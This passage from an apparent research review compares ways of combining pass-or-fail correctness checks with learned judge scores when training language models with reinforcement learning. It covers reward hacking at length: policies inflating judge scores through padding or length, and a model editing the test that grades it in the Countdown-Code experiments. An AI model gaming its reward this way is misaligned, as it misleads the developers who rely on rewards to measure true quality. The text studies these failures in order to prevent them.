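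Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to 51.6%. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, and success still fell to 23.4%. An amplified signal can therefore do harm even when the agent cannot exploit it.

Task success is a sound measure of true quality here. But a rule scored the predictions, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic without showing how a judge or reward model would fail. Many of the comparisons also use only one random seed.

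A gate provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, which can be common. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that in 18.34% of groups of eight, every attempt earned zero under a pass-or-fail reward. The paper treats this as a problem and fixes it with a denser reward that includes a rubric score. When the objective part of that reward is the same for every attempt in a group, the rubric score alone determines which attempts are reinforced.

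When every output passes the correctness check, the gate no longer helps. A sum gives each output a reward of *w<sub>c</sub>* + *w<sub>s</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*, a gated bonus gives 1 + *ws<sub>i</sub>*, and a product gives *s<sub>i</sub>*. Subtracting the mean removes the constants and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weights, so all three produce the same advantages.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) derived this result for a gated bonus in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. The gate was agreement with the majority answer. The bonus, based on the model's own token probabilities, could change a reward by at most 0.05, while the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing answers differed by about 2. But when all the answers in a group agreed, the bonus alone produced advantages of normal size, even though those answers could all be wrong.

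Full-strength steering is not always harmful. Two versions of the bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about two percentage points compared with the same training without a bonus. Training lasted only two passes over 30 problems, which left the policy little opportunity to exploit the bonus.

The next table gives the share of groups in which the learned score alone determines the advantages. These shares are calculated from the formulas, assuming groups of eight independent outputs, and were not measured in training runs.

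| Pass rate | Sum or band | Gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| 95% | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| 5% on half the prompts, 95% on the rest | 66% | 33% | 33% |

A policy trained under a gate thus becomes more exposed to the learned score as it improves. The last row matters because prompts differ in difficulty. Uniform groups could be two thirds of the data even when the average pass rate is 50%, which might lead a developer to think they are rare.

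The weight does limit the learned score's influence in groups that mix passing and failing outputs, so that influence jumps when every output passes. For example, a gated bonus might have *w* = 0.2 and learned scores that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If seven of eight outputs pass, the advantages of those seven have a standard deviation of about 0.055. If all eight pass, the standard deviation is 1, so the learned score has about 18 times as much influence.

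A developer can avoid this by discarding groups in which every output passes or every output fails, though that leaves less training data. Wang discarded only the all-fail groups, which removed 23–77% of the samples at each step. This prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

If the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean, each weight still controls how much its reward contributes. With a weight of 0.2 on the learned score, the four failing answers above get advantages of −0.04, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.04. In a group where half the outputs pass, a check with a weight of 1 contributes +0.5 to the advantage of each passing output and −0.5 to that of each failing one. The learned score still determines the advantages in all-fail and all-pass groups, but it can move the policy much less.

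*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives a second reason not to divide by the standard deviation. If each learned score is true quality plus noise, then when scores are close together, their standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward came from a reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

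But removing the division by the standard deviation can also make a useful reward too weak to learn from. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the right output format. Ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct formatting. Without the division, correct formatting stayed at 0% on average over five runs, although accuracy on the calls fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%.

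### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them. With *A<sub>k</sub>* for the advantage computed from reward *k* alone,

$$A = w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2 + \dots + w_n A_n$$

The method, called GDPO, then normalises these totals across the batch. It addresses a loss of information in ordinary GRPO. Suppose a group has two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second output earns both rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages, whereas GDPO doubles them.

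Separate normalisation has two opposite effects on a learned score. In an all-fail group, the check's advantage is zero and the learned part is *w<sub>s</sub>A<sub>s</sub>*, so the weight no longer cancels within the group. In a mixed group, GDPO rescales a narrow range of learned scores to the same spread as the check's. If half the outputs pass and the learned scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an equally weighted sum gives the check five times the influence of the score, whereas GDPO gives them equal influence.

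In the four-answer example with equal weights, the persuasive wrong answer scores below the mean under a plain sum but gets an advantage of +0.15 under GDPO. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage priority inversion", because a secondary reward has reversed the sign of the advantage set by the primary reward.

The normalisation across the batch then brings back part of the cancellation. Suppose the check varies in a fraction *q* of the groups, the learned score varies in all of them, and the two are uncorrelated. In a group where the check does not vary, the learned score's advantages have a standard deviation of

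$$\frac{w_s}{\sqrt{q\,w_c^2 + w_s^2}}$$

With *w<sub>c</sub>* = 1 and *w<sub>s</sub>* = 0.2, this value is 0.20 if every group is mixed, 0.53 if a tenth of the groups are, and 1 if none are. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the corresponding effect for a single reward. If the reward varies within *M* of *B* groups, the batch step multiplies those groups' advantages by √(*B*/*M*).

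Results with separate normalisation are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026), which combined two rewards that need no answer key, found that accuracy stayed near its peak with separate normalisation but gradually fell with a plain sum. In Wang's experiment, a version of the method avoided collapse but reached only 31.2% success, well below the baseline without the extra reward. *What Broke & Why* lists four failed attempts and attributes them mainly to dilution of the correctness signal, though one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. The formula predicts dilution when normalisation makes auxiliary rewards that varied little beforehand count as much as correctness.

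### GDPO's conditioned rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested "conditioned rewards", in which an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a threshold. When the harder reward is a pass-or-fail check, the condition is a correctness gate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a mathematics competition, were as follows.

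| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With a separate length reward, the model's answers became shorter but less accurate. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly raised it. Once a gate made the length reward depend on correctness, changing its weight had a steadier effect. Only the gate combined with separate normalisation beat the untrained model's accuracy on AIME. On MATH, an easier test, the accuracies of all four methods were within one percentage point of each other.

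The length rule was the part of the reward that the model could exploit, and the study measured true quality by accuracy on problems outside the training set. The study supports gating a reward that is easy to earn, but it had no learned score, and a judge can be fooled in ways that a length limit can't.

In principle, the two techniques complement each other when the gated reward is a learned score. The gate removes the learning signal from all-fail groups, and separate normalisation preserves the learned score's weight in all-pass groups, at least until those groups dominate the batch.

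### What a gate leaves open

A gate blocks only exploits that make the output fail the correctness check. If padding raises the judge's score without changing the list of countries, the padded answer still passes and receives the extra reward.

It also inherits every false pass. Split the passing outputs into a share *p<sub>G</sub>* that is truly correct and a share *p<sub>H</sub>* that the check wrongly accepts, with average learned scores *m<sub>G</sub>* and *m<sub>H</sub>*. The product then earns

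$$E[R] = p_G\,m_G + p_H\,m_H$$

As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes, moving probability between correct outputs and wrongly accepted ones leaves the check's own reward unchanged. When the check is multiplied by a learned score, the same move can raise the reward. Suppose 40% of outputs are correct with an average score of 0.6, and 10% are wrongly accepted with an average score of 0.9. The reward is 0.33. If the policy replaces a quarter of its correct outputs with wrongly accepted ones and the average scores stay the same, the reward rises to 0.36 while true correctness falls to 30%.

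The product can also discourage false passes, if the judge detects them and gives them low scores. Whether the learned score makes a faulty check better or worse depends on which of *m<sub>G</sub>* and *m<sub>H</sub>* is larger, and optimisation can change that during training.

A gate gives no training signal when every attempt fails the correctness check. Under ordinary GRPO, softening the gate or adding a fallback brings back the all-fail problem, even if failed attempts get only a small learned reward.

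### A sum that acts like a logical AND

Not every sum lets a strong score make up for a weak one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one that resists this from a probabilistic goal, which is to produce outputs that are good in every respect. They call an output good in respect *i* if people would prefer it to a reference answer. A reward model trained on comparisons gives the probability of this as σ(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup>), where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its score for the output, *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup> its score for the reference, and σ the logistic function. If the judgments are independent for a given prompt and output, the probability that the output is good in all respects is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

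$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Training that maximises *u* minus a KL penalty of strength γ produces a policy proportional to the starting policy times exp(*u*/γ). When γ = 1, each output's new probability is proportional to its original probability times the chance that the output is good in every respect.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. If the raw scores are log-odds, their sum is the same for both answers, because the second answer's high score makes up for its low one. The transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer, whose two chances multiply to 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the other, a ratio of about 1.8.

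The transformation also gives diminishing returns, so a policy gains little by pushing the reward model's score to extremes. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the policy's probability of giving that answer by 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

In experiments that trained a model to be helpful and harmless, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores at every level of KL divergence. The paper attributes this mainly to the AND effect at low divergence and to reduced reward hacking at high divergence. In separate tests with a single reward, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. A larger reward model and a prompted language model measured quality in these tests. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference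 data as the rewards used in training, so it could have shared their mistakes. The study included no correctness check.

The same reasoning extends to a check, though the paper does not extend it. Suppose a passing answer is truly correct with probability 0.95 and a failing one with probability 0.05. If the judge assigns a failing answer a 90% chance of being good, its joint probability is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. It outranks a passing answer only if the judge assigns the passing answer less than about a 5% chance of being good. As the check's error rates approach zero, this soft AND becomes a hard gate.

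Several of the assumptions fail in practice. Independence fails if a confident tone makes a judge more likely to mark an answer as both accurate and insightful. The reward model's probabilities can become less reliable as training optimises against them. The formula for the final policy assumes that training maximises the KL-penalised average reward, but GRPO changes this objective by normalising rewards within each group. If every output in a group fails the check, each reward contains the same log 0.05 term, so subtracting the group mean removes it and the ranking depends only on the judge's score.

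### Why no combination is safe under every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

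Their main theorem shows that this guarantee almost never holds. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

A combined reward can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose useless, middling and excellent reports have true values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the combined reward gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always writes middling reports has a true value of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.9. A policy that writes excellent reports 60% of the time and useless ones otherwise has a higher true value, 0.6, but an average reward of only 0.6. Changing the weights, bands or gates avoids this problem only if the resulting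 reward ranks every mixture of outputs correctly.

The theorem is strict in ways that limit how well it applies in practice. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if training would never reach either one. The theorem also covers every possible policy in a finite environment, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy does exist for any finite set of distinct policies. They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and they advise limiting either the policies available or the amount of optimisation.

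*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. A gated reward could avoid hacking in this sense even if it is hackable under the stricter definition. Whether it does depends on which policies training reaches, which the algebra does not determine.

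## Experiments that compare gates with weighted sums

To find out how the formula for combining the check and the learned score affects the trained policy, researchers have to change the formula while keeping the model, data, check and learned score the same. Few studies do this. The idea of enforcing judges' verdicts as constraints, instead of tuning weights by hand, dates from at least 2024, but most direct comparisons are newer. The policy exploited the learned score in some of these comparisons and the check in others.

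### Scoring the reasoning behind a program

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a correctness gate. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to reason about a programming problem and then write a solution. The check ran the solution on test cases and gave 1 only if the solution passed them all. A reward model scored the reasoning between 0 and 1.

To train the reward model, the researchers had a larger model write reasoning, then improve it, and then damage it, for example by inserting a factual error or a logical gap. The reward model learned to prefer the better version, but it was not very accurate. On 219 pairs the researchers had checked by hand, it picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

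Fan and colleagues compared three formulas. With *f* for a correct format and *q* for the share of test cases passed, they are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = f + c + s, \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = f + c + q\,s, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = f + c + c\,s$$

Over the first 500 training steps, the hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems held out from training, followed by the soft gate and then the plain sum. Under the plain sum, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Under the hard gate, it rose slowly and stayed moderate while performance on LiveCodeBench improved.

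This is reward hacking of the learned score, and the gate prevented it. With equal weights, a failing program could at best tie with a passing one, so the hacking more likely came from groups in which every program failed. In those groups, the sum lets the reasoning score alone decide which programs to reinforce. Such groups were probably common, because before training the model solved only 3.8% of LiveCodeBench's medium problems and 6.9% of its hard ones.

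The difference between the two reasoning-score curves may partly reflect how the scores are calculated. If the curve for the gated run counts failing programs as zero, it can't rise above the pass rate, however much the policy pads the reasoning behind its working programs. LiveCodeBench might not reveal padding either, because it measures whether the code works, and a policy could pad its reasoning without breaking the code. However, after full training, the gated policy wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than a policy trained on the check and format rewards alone, which is evidence against the simplest kind of padding.

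Full training with the check and format rewards raised average performance across several coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 54.9%, and adding the gated reasoning score raised it to 58.5%. Of 166 LiveCodeBench problems, the check-only policy solved 39 and the gated policy solved 46. All seven extra solutions were to easy or medium problems, and both policies solved 7 of the 72 hard ones. A gate might well have this effect, because it rarely uses the learned score on problems that the policy rarely solves.

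A second experiment, on mathematics, gave similar results with smaller numbers. The gated score raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 26.7% to 33.3%, which is two more problems out of 30, and left accuracy on MATH500 unchanged at 83.0%.

The choice of reward model still affected performance when the gate was used. When Fan and colleagues replaced their reward model with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, performance on LiveCodeBench was lower.

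### A learned score that guards the check

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies the check by their discriminator's score. They compare this product with an equally weighted sum on two tasks. Choosing the product or the sum made a large difference on one task and very little on the other.

Bug fixing was the task where it hardly mattered. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty contest programs, each with tests and a human-written fix, and kept 500 for evaluation. When they rewarded only passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although its prompt told it not to. With the product, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. They measured edit size by counting the tokens each fix inserted or deleted, and this count was not part of the reward.

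The weighted sum gave results similar to the gate's. Damani and colleagues explain that a program close to the original is more likely to look like a human fix, so the discriminator's score favours small edits even without a gate. Training on the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy, which suggests its score contained little information about correctness.

The formula mattered much more on Countdown-Code, the testbed for cheating introduced earlier. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test used to grade it, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The training reward comes from running the returned test, so a model can earn it by editing the test to accept anything. Running the original test shows whether the solution is right. Damani and colleagues define the hacking rate as the average training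 reward minus the average reward under the original test.

Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on another model's demonstrations, a tenth of which cheated. Further training on the check alone produced hacking rates above 96% at all three KL penalty strengths they tried, including zero. With the product, the hacking rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained on the original test. They suggest that the penalty failed because it compares policies token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's tokens.

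The sum did much worse than the product on this task. The next table shows why, using made-up discriminator scores of 0.5 for an honest answer and 0.02 for one with an edited test.

| Output | Check | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Under the sum, cheating gets twice the reward of an honest failure, so a model that can't yet solve the problem learns to cheat. The product gives cheating almost no reward.

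In this experiment, the learned score stopped the policy from exploiting the check. The 1% figure therefore shows that a low value of either factor in a product can cancel the reward, which helps if one factor detects what the other misses. It doesn't show that a gate protects a learned score.

The result may also depend on Damani and colleagues' choice to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains one cheating answer worth 0.02 and seven honest failures worth 0. Without the division, the cheating answer gets an advantage of about +0.02. With it, the advantage is +2.65, the same as if the cheating answer had earned a full reward of 1. The experiments compared the product and the sum only without the division, so it is unclear whether the product would have worked as well with ordinary GRPO.

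The discriminator also kept learning during training. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to near zero, probably because the discriminator had by then been trained on enough cheating answers to classify them as model-written. A frozen reward model can't adapt like this. The method needs mostly honest demonstrations, because the discriminator rewards answers that resemble them.

A third experiment, on story writing, used learned scores for both factors. No program can check a story, so a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, replaced the check by comparing each story with one written by a person. The policy was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers measured quality with a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, which was given a different prompt. They also had it label 15 features of style in 200 stories.

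The product raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. It also produced overwritten stories 30% of the time, while the other methods produced almost none. The stronger judge did not penalise this sameness enough to change the ranking.

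In the story experiment, the product did not protect the learned score when the discriminator read whole stories. The discriminator relied heavily on story length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues fixed this without changing the formula, by giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of whole stories.

### When the main reward is continuous

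A correctness gate needs a check that passes or fails. If the main reward is a reward model's score, a developer has to either choose a threshold above which the gate opens or multiply the two rewards. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested both options while training chat models to give shorter answers.

Their main reward *R* is a reward model's score for an answer relative to a reference answer, mapped to a value between 0 and 1. The other term is a simple function of length,

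$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ the average length in its group and α the strength of the pressure. The three combinations are

$$R + \lambda S, \qquad R \cdot S, \qquad R + \mathbb{1}[R > \tau]\,(S - 1)$$

The last formula is a gate with threshold τ, where the bracketed indicator is 1 if *R* exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. If *R* can only be 0 or 1, the gate and the product are equivalent, because both give 0 for a failing answer and *S* for a passing one. They differ only when *R* can take values in between.

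In the chat experiment, the product matched ordinary GRPO's score from the reward model while limiting the length of answers. The gate scored lower than ordinary GRPO at every threshold that Li and colleagues tried, and its answers were shorter than the starting model's. In a separate comparison, the sum lowered the task reward for every value of λ, because the policy could earn reward for short answers even when they were bad.

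Li and colleagues attribute the gate's failure to the sudden jump at the threshold, but the direction of the jump may matter more. Since *S* is below 1, the gated term is a penalty, so an answer that improves enough to cross the threshold loses reward. With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, and a threshold of 0.5, an answer of average length would receive a reward of 0.48 at *R* = 0.48 but only 0.27 at *R* = 0.52. In the chat experiments α was 0.00133, so the loss would be about 0.001. Even that loss could matter when all the scores in a group are close together, because GRPO magnifies small differences.

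A gated bonus would increase the reward sharply at the threshold, so it would not discourage improvement in this way. The result is therefore a good reason not to gate a penalty on a continuous score, but weaker evidence against counting a judge's bonus only above a threshold.

Li and colleagues also derived how the product changes the training signal. With μ for group means, an output's distance from the mean reward is

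$$RS - E[RS] = R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \text{Cov}(R, S)$$

In the first term, length counts in proportion to *R*, so it has little influence on a poor answer. In a sum, the corresponding term is λ(*S* − μ<sub>S</sub>), which does not depend on *R*. But normalisation cancels *R* if all the answers in a group have the same positive *R*, so a group of equally poor answers gets the same pressure to be short as a group of equally good ones.

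The chat results show how a policy can exploit a reward model through length. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 66.6 to 85.8, while its average answer grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. That benchmark was scored without a correction for length. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, the model's win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. Training with the product instead raised the scores to 85.9 and 44.1%, with answers on Arena-Hard-Auto averaging 1,377 tokens. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks under ordinary GRPO, and more with the product.

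In these experiments the policy exploited the learned score, and a rule about length limited the damage. The rule works only against an exploit that the developers already know about. It would not stop the policy from using an authoritative tone that raises the learned score without adding words. Language models judged both benchmarks, so any weakness they share with the reward model would not show up in the results.

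### Banded scores against plain sums

Tao and colleagues used math problems to compare HERO, their banded method, with plain sums of rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems, using a rule-based checker and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They tested on four sets of problems whose answers a program can check, and on two whose answers come in formats that a program can't easily check. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference solution.

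On the four easily checked sets, training on the reward model alone gave an average of 56.4%, and training on the check alone gave 58.3%. Weighted sums of the two gave 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check. HERO reached 62.0%.

The size of HERO's lead on the two harder sets is uncertain. The table comparing HERO with weighted sums lists the best sum at 61.4% and HERO at 73.2%. But in the main results, 73.2% is HERO's score on only one of the two sets, and its average over both is 66.3%. If the figures for the sums are averages over both sets, HERO's lead is 4.9 percentage points instead of 11.8.

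The paper has another inconsistency of this kind in its results for training on hard-to-check problems. The text gives check-only training 47.4% on the harder test sets, well below the 53.7% for the reward model alone. The results table gives it 54.2%, slightly above the reward model, and lists 47.4% as the check-only average on the easy sets. By the table's figures, HERO's 56.5% is 2.3 points better than check-only training, not the 9.1 implied by the text. The table also has identical reward-model results on all four easy sets for two different training sets, which looks like a copying error.

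The sums may also have been badly scaled. AceMath's scores are not limited to between 0 and 1. Tao and colleagues tested cut-offs from 1 to 7 for accepting an answer, and in one training run the average score climbed above 40. If they added raw scores to the check's result with equal weights, a failing answer would outrank a passing one whenever the reward model scored it more than one point higher. HERO confines the same scores to within 0.05 of 0 for failures and within 0.05 of 1 for passes. The comparison supports limiting the range of the learned score, but a sum of properly scaled scores might have done nearly as well.

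When every answer in a group fails, HERO ranks the answers by the reward model alone. Ordinary GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, which cancels the effect of the narrow band just as it cancels a small weight. A plain sum would give exactly the same advantages, so any benefit of the bands must come from groups that mix passes and failures.

Tao and colleagues found that grading failures mattered more than grading passes. When failures received graded rewards and all passes received the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on problems that were harder to check. A correctness gate would have discarded the differences between failed answers. These differences were useful because the reward model, AceMath, had learned to recognise correct mathematics. In a typical group of passing and failing answers from one training step, it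 scored a passing answer above a failing one 92% of the time. The checker also rejects some correct answers, and the reward model can give them some credit.

The gain from HERO's weighting of prompts by how much their scores vary is harder to explain. The weighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on those that are harder to check. But the published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels that factor. Either the implementation applied the factor after the division or left out the division, or the improvement is variation between training runs.

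Tao and colleagues also trained on the reward model alone, without a correctness check. On problems that are hard to check, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost nothing by step 150. Accuracy did not collapse when they used the same reward model to train on easily checked problems.

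HERO scored 80.0% on MATH500 after training on hard-to-check problems, so it evidently avoided such a collapse. But the main results list 79.6% for the reward model alone on the same kind of data, which can't be the score from the end of the collapsed run. The final scores therefore don't show how much the bands helped prevent collapse.

A plain sum can also look adequate under little optimisation pressure. RewardAgent, a system from 2025, adds correctness signals to a preference score. Tao and colleagues contrast this approach with their own. RewardAgent's developers tested the sum by selecting the best of several outputs and by using DPO, a method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither test gives a policy thousands of rounds to find new outputs that the score overrates, so good results are weak evidence that the sum would work in online reinforcement learning.

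### Fallback use against always-on scores

Agrawal and colleagues use the learned score only when every solution in a group fails. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and compared this rule with training on the process reward model alone. They made the comparison for two methods of turning step scores into a reward, their own and a simpler one that multiplies all the step scores in a solution. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of their six benchmarks.

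| Training signal | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Multiplied step scores only | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Check, with multiplied step scores as fallback | 25.3 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate's step scores only | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| Check, with VeriGate's step scores as fallback | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

Restoring the check greatly improved the simpler method and gave VeriGate a smaller but clear improvement, so most of the benefit came from having a check at all. Compared with the check alone, the fallback helped mainly on AMC, a competition set on which the scores correspond to only 83 problems. A corrected version of GRPO with no learned score reached 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

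Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains in accuracy over ordinary GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Relative gains are large where baseline accuracy is low. For the larger model, solving one more of the 30 AIME problems counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy improves by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

In a separate comparison with a sum, Agrawal and colleagues added the check's result, times a weight λ between 0 and 1, to the score of every step on every prompt. Raising λ did not consistently improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it on GSM8K and AMC. But this sum was unusual because it counted the check at every step. If VeriGate's usual totals over later steps still applied, a correct ten-step solution would receive up to 10λ from the check and a correct five-step one only up to 5λ, so the reward would favour long solutions.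 A sum that counted the check once per solution might have done better.

The researchers measured hacking by counting wrong answers that the process reward model scored highly. VeriGate produced far fewer of these than the multiplied step scores did, across a wide range of score cut-offs. The prompts were ones where every sampled solution still failed after one epoch of ordinary GRPO. On such prompts a fallback nearly always uses the learned score, so the difference probably comes more from how VeriGate turns step scores into advantages than from its rule about when to use them.

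Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages don't change when a trick shifts or rescales all the step totals in a group equally. But a trick that raises individual step scores shifts the totals unequally. For example, adding 0.1 to every step raises the total at the start of a ten-step solution by 1.0 and that of a five-step solution by only 0.5, so a policy could still gain by writing more steps.

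Both policies were also scored with Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model that was not used in training. The policy trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 on the training reward model but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it had adapted less to the quirks of the model used in training. The correctness check accepted 1.7% of the first policy's answers and 1.6% of VeriGate's, so VeriGate reduced the inflation of the learned score without producing more correct answers.

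## Experiments in which the correctness check is itself wrong

Most of the comparisons so far assumed that the correctness check was right. The exception was Countdown-Code, where a policy could edit the test that graded it, and VARL's discriminator kept such cheating from increasing the policy's reward. Checks on open-ended work tend to be weaker than a good test suite, and when a check gates the learned reward, each of its mistakes causes a learned score to be wrongly counted or wrongly ignored.

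### False passes and false failures

A check gives a false pass when it accepts a wrong output and a false failure when it rejects a correct one. Suppose the check on the pension answer searches the text for the countries on the reference list. An answer that names every country in Europe passes, and a gate then adds the judge's score for its argument. An answer that says "Czechia" where the list says "Czech Republic" fails and gets no reward, however good its argument is.

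Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the errors are random, the check pays a correct output 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the difference as

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any reward that correct and wrong outputs both receive. In theory, random errors therefore slow learning by a factor of *J* but don't change its direction as long as *J* is positive.

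A gate also rewards wrong answers that pass the check, and this reward rises with their learned score, so the policy can gain by making its wrong answers more persuasive. A correct answer would usually still get a higher reward, so this matters mainly on prompts the policy can't solve.

On those prompts, even rare false passes have a large effect. If the check accepts 2% of wrong outputs, a group of eight wrong outputs contains at least one false pass 15% of the time, and ordinary GRPO strongly reinforces a lone pass even if its learned score is low. When the check is used as a gate, false failures reduce the training signal. A policy that is right 30% of the time produces no correct output in 6% of groups of eight, but if the check wrongly rejects 40% of correct outputs, nothing passes in 20% of groups.

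Different checks err in different directions. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of correct ones on average, and far more on general science questions. Test suites for code err by accepting wrong solutions. In one audit they cite, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A language model checking answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.5.

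The survey's main conclusion is that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the noise. But when a check accepted any response containing a certain keyword, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a clean check. The policy did not exploit a version of this flaw that worked only half the time. Random noise alone can also cause collapse, as it did in a Llama model of similar size when 30% of rewards were flipped.

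### Why the training record can't reveal false passes

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out when training on a faulty check makes a policy worse. Let *p* be the share of outputs the check accepts and *q* the share of those that are false passes, so that true correctness is *p*(1 − *q*). Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

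The first term is what the policy gains by passing more often, and the second is what it loses as false passes make up a larger share of accepted outputs. When the second term is larger, reward rises while correctness falls.

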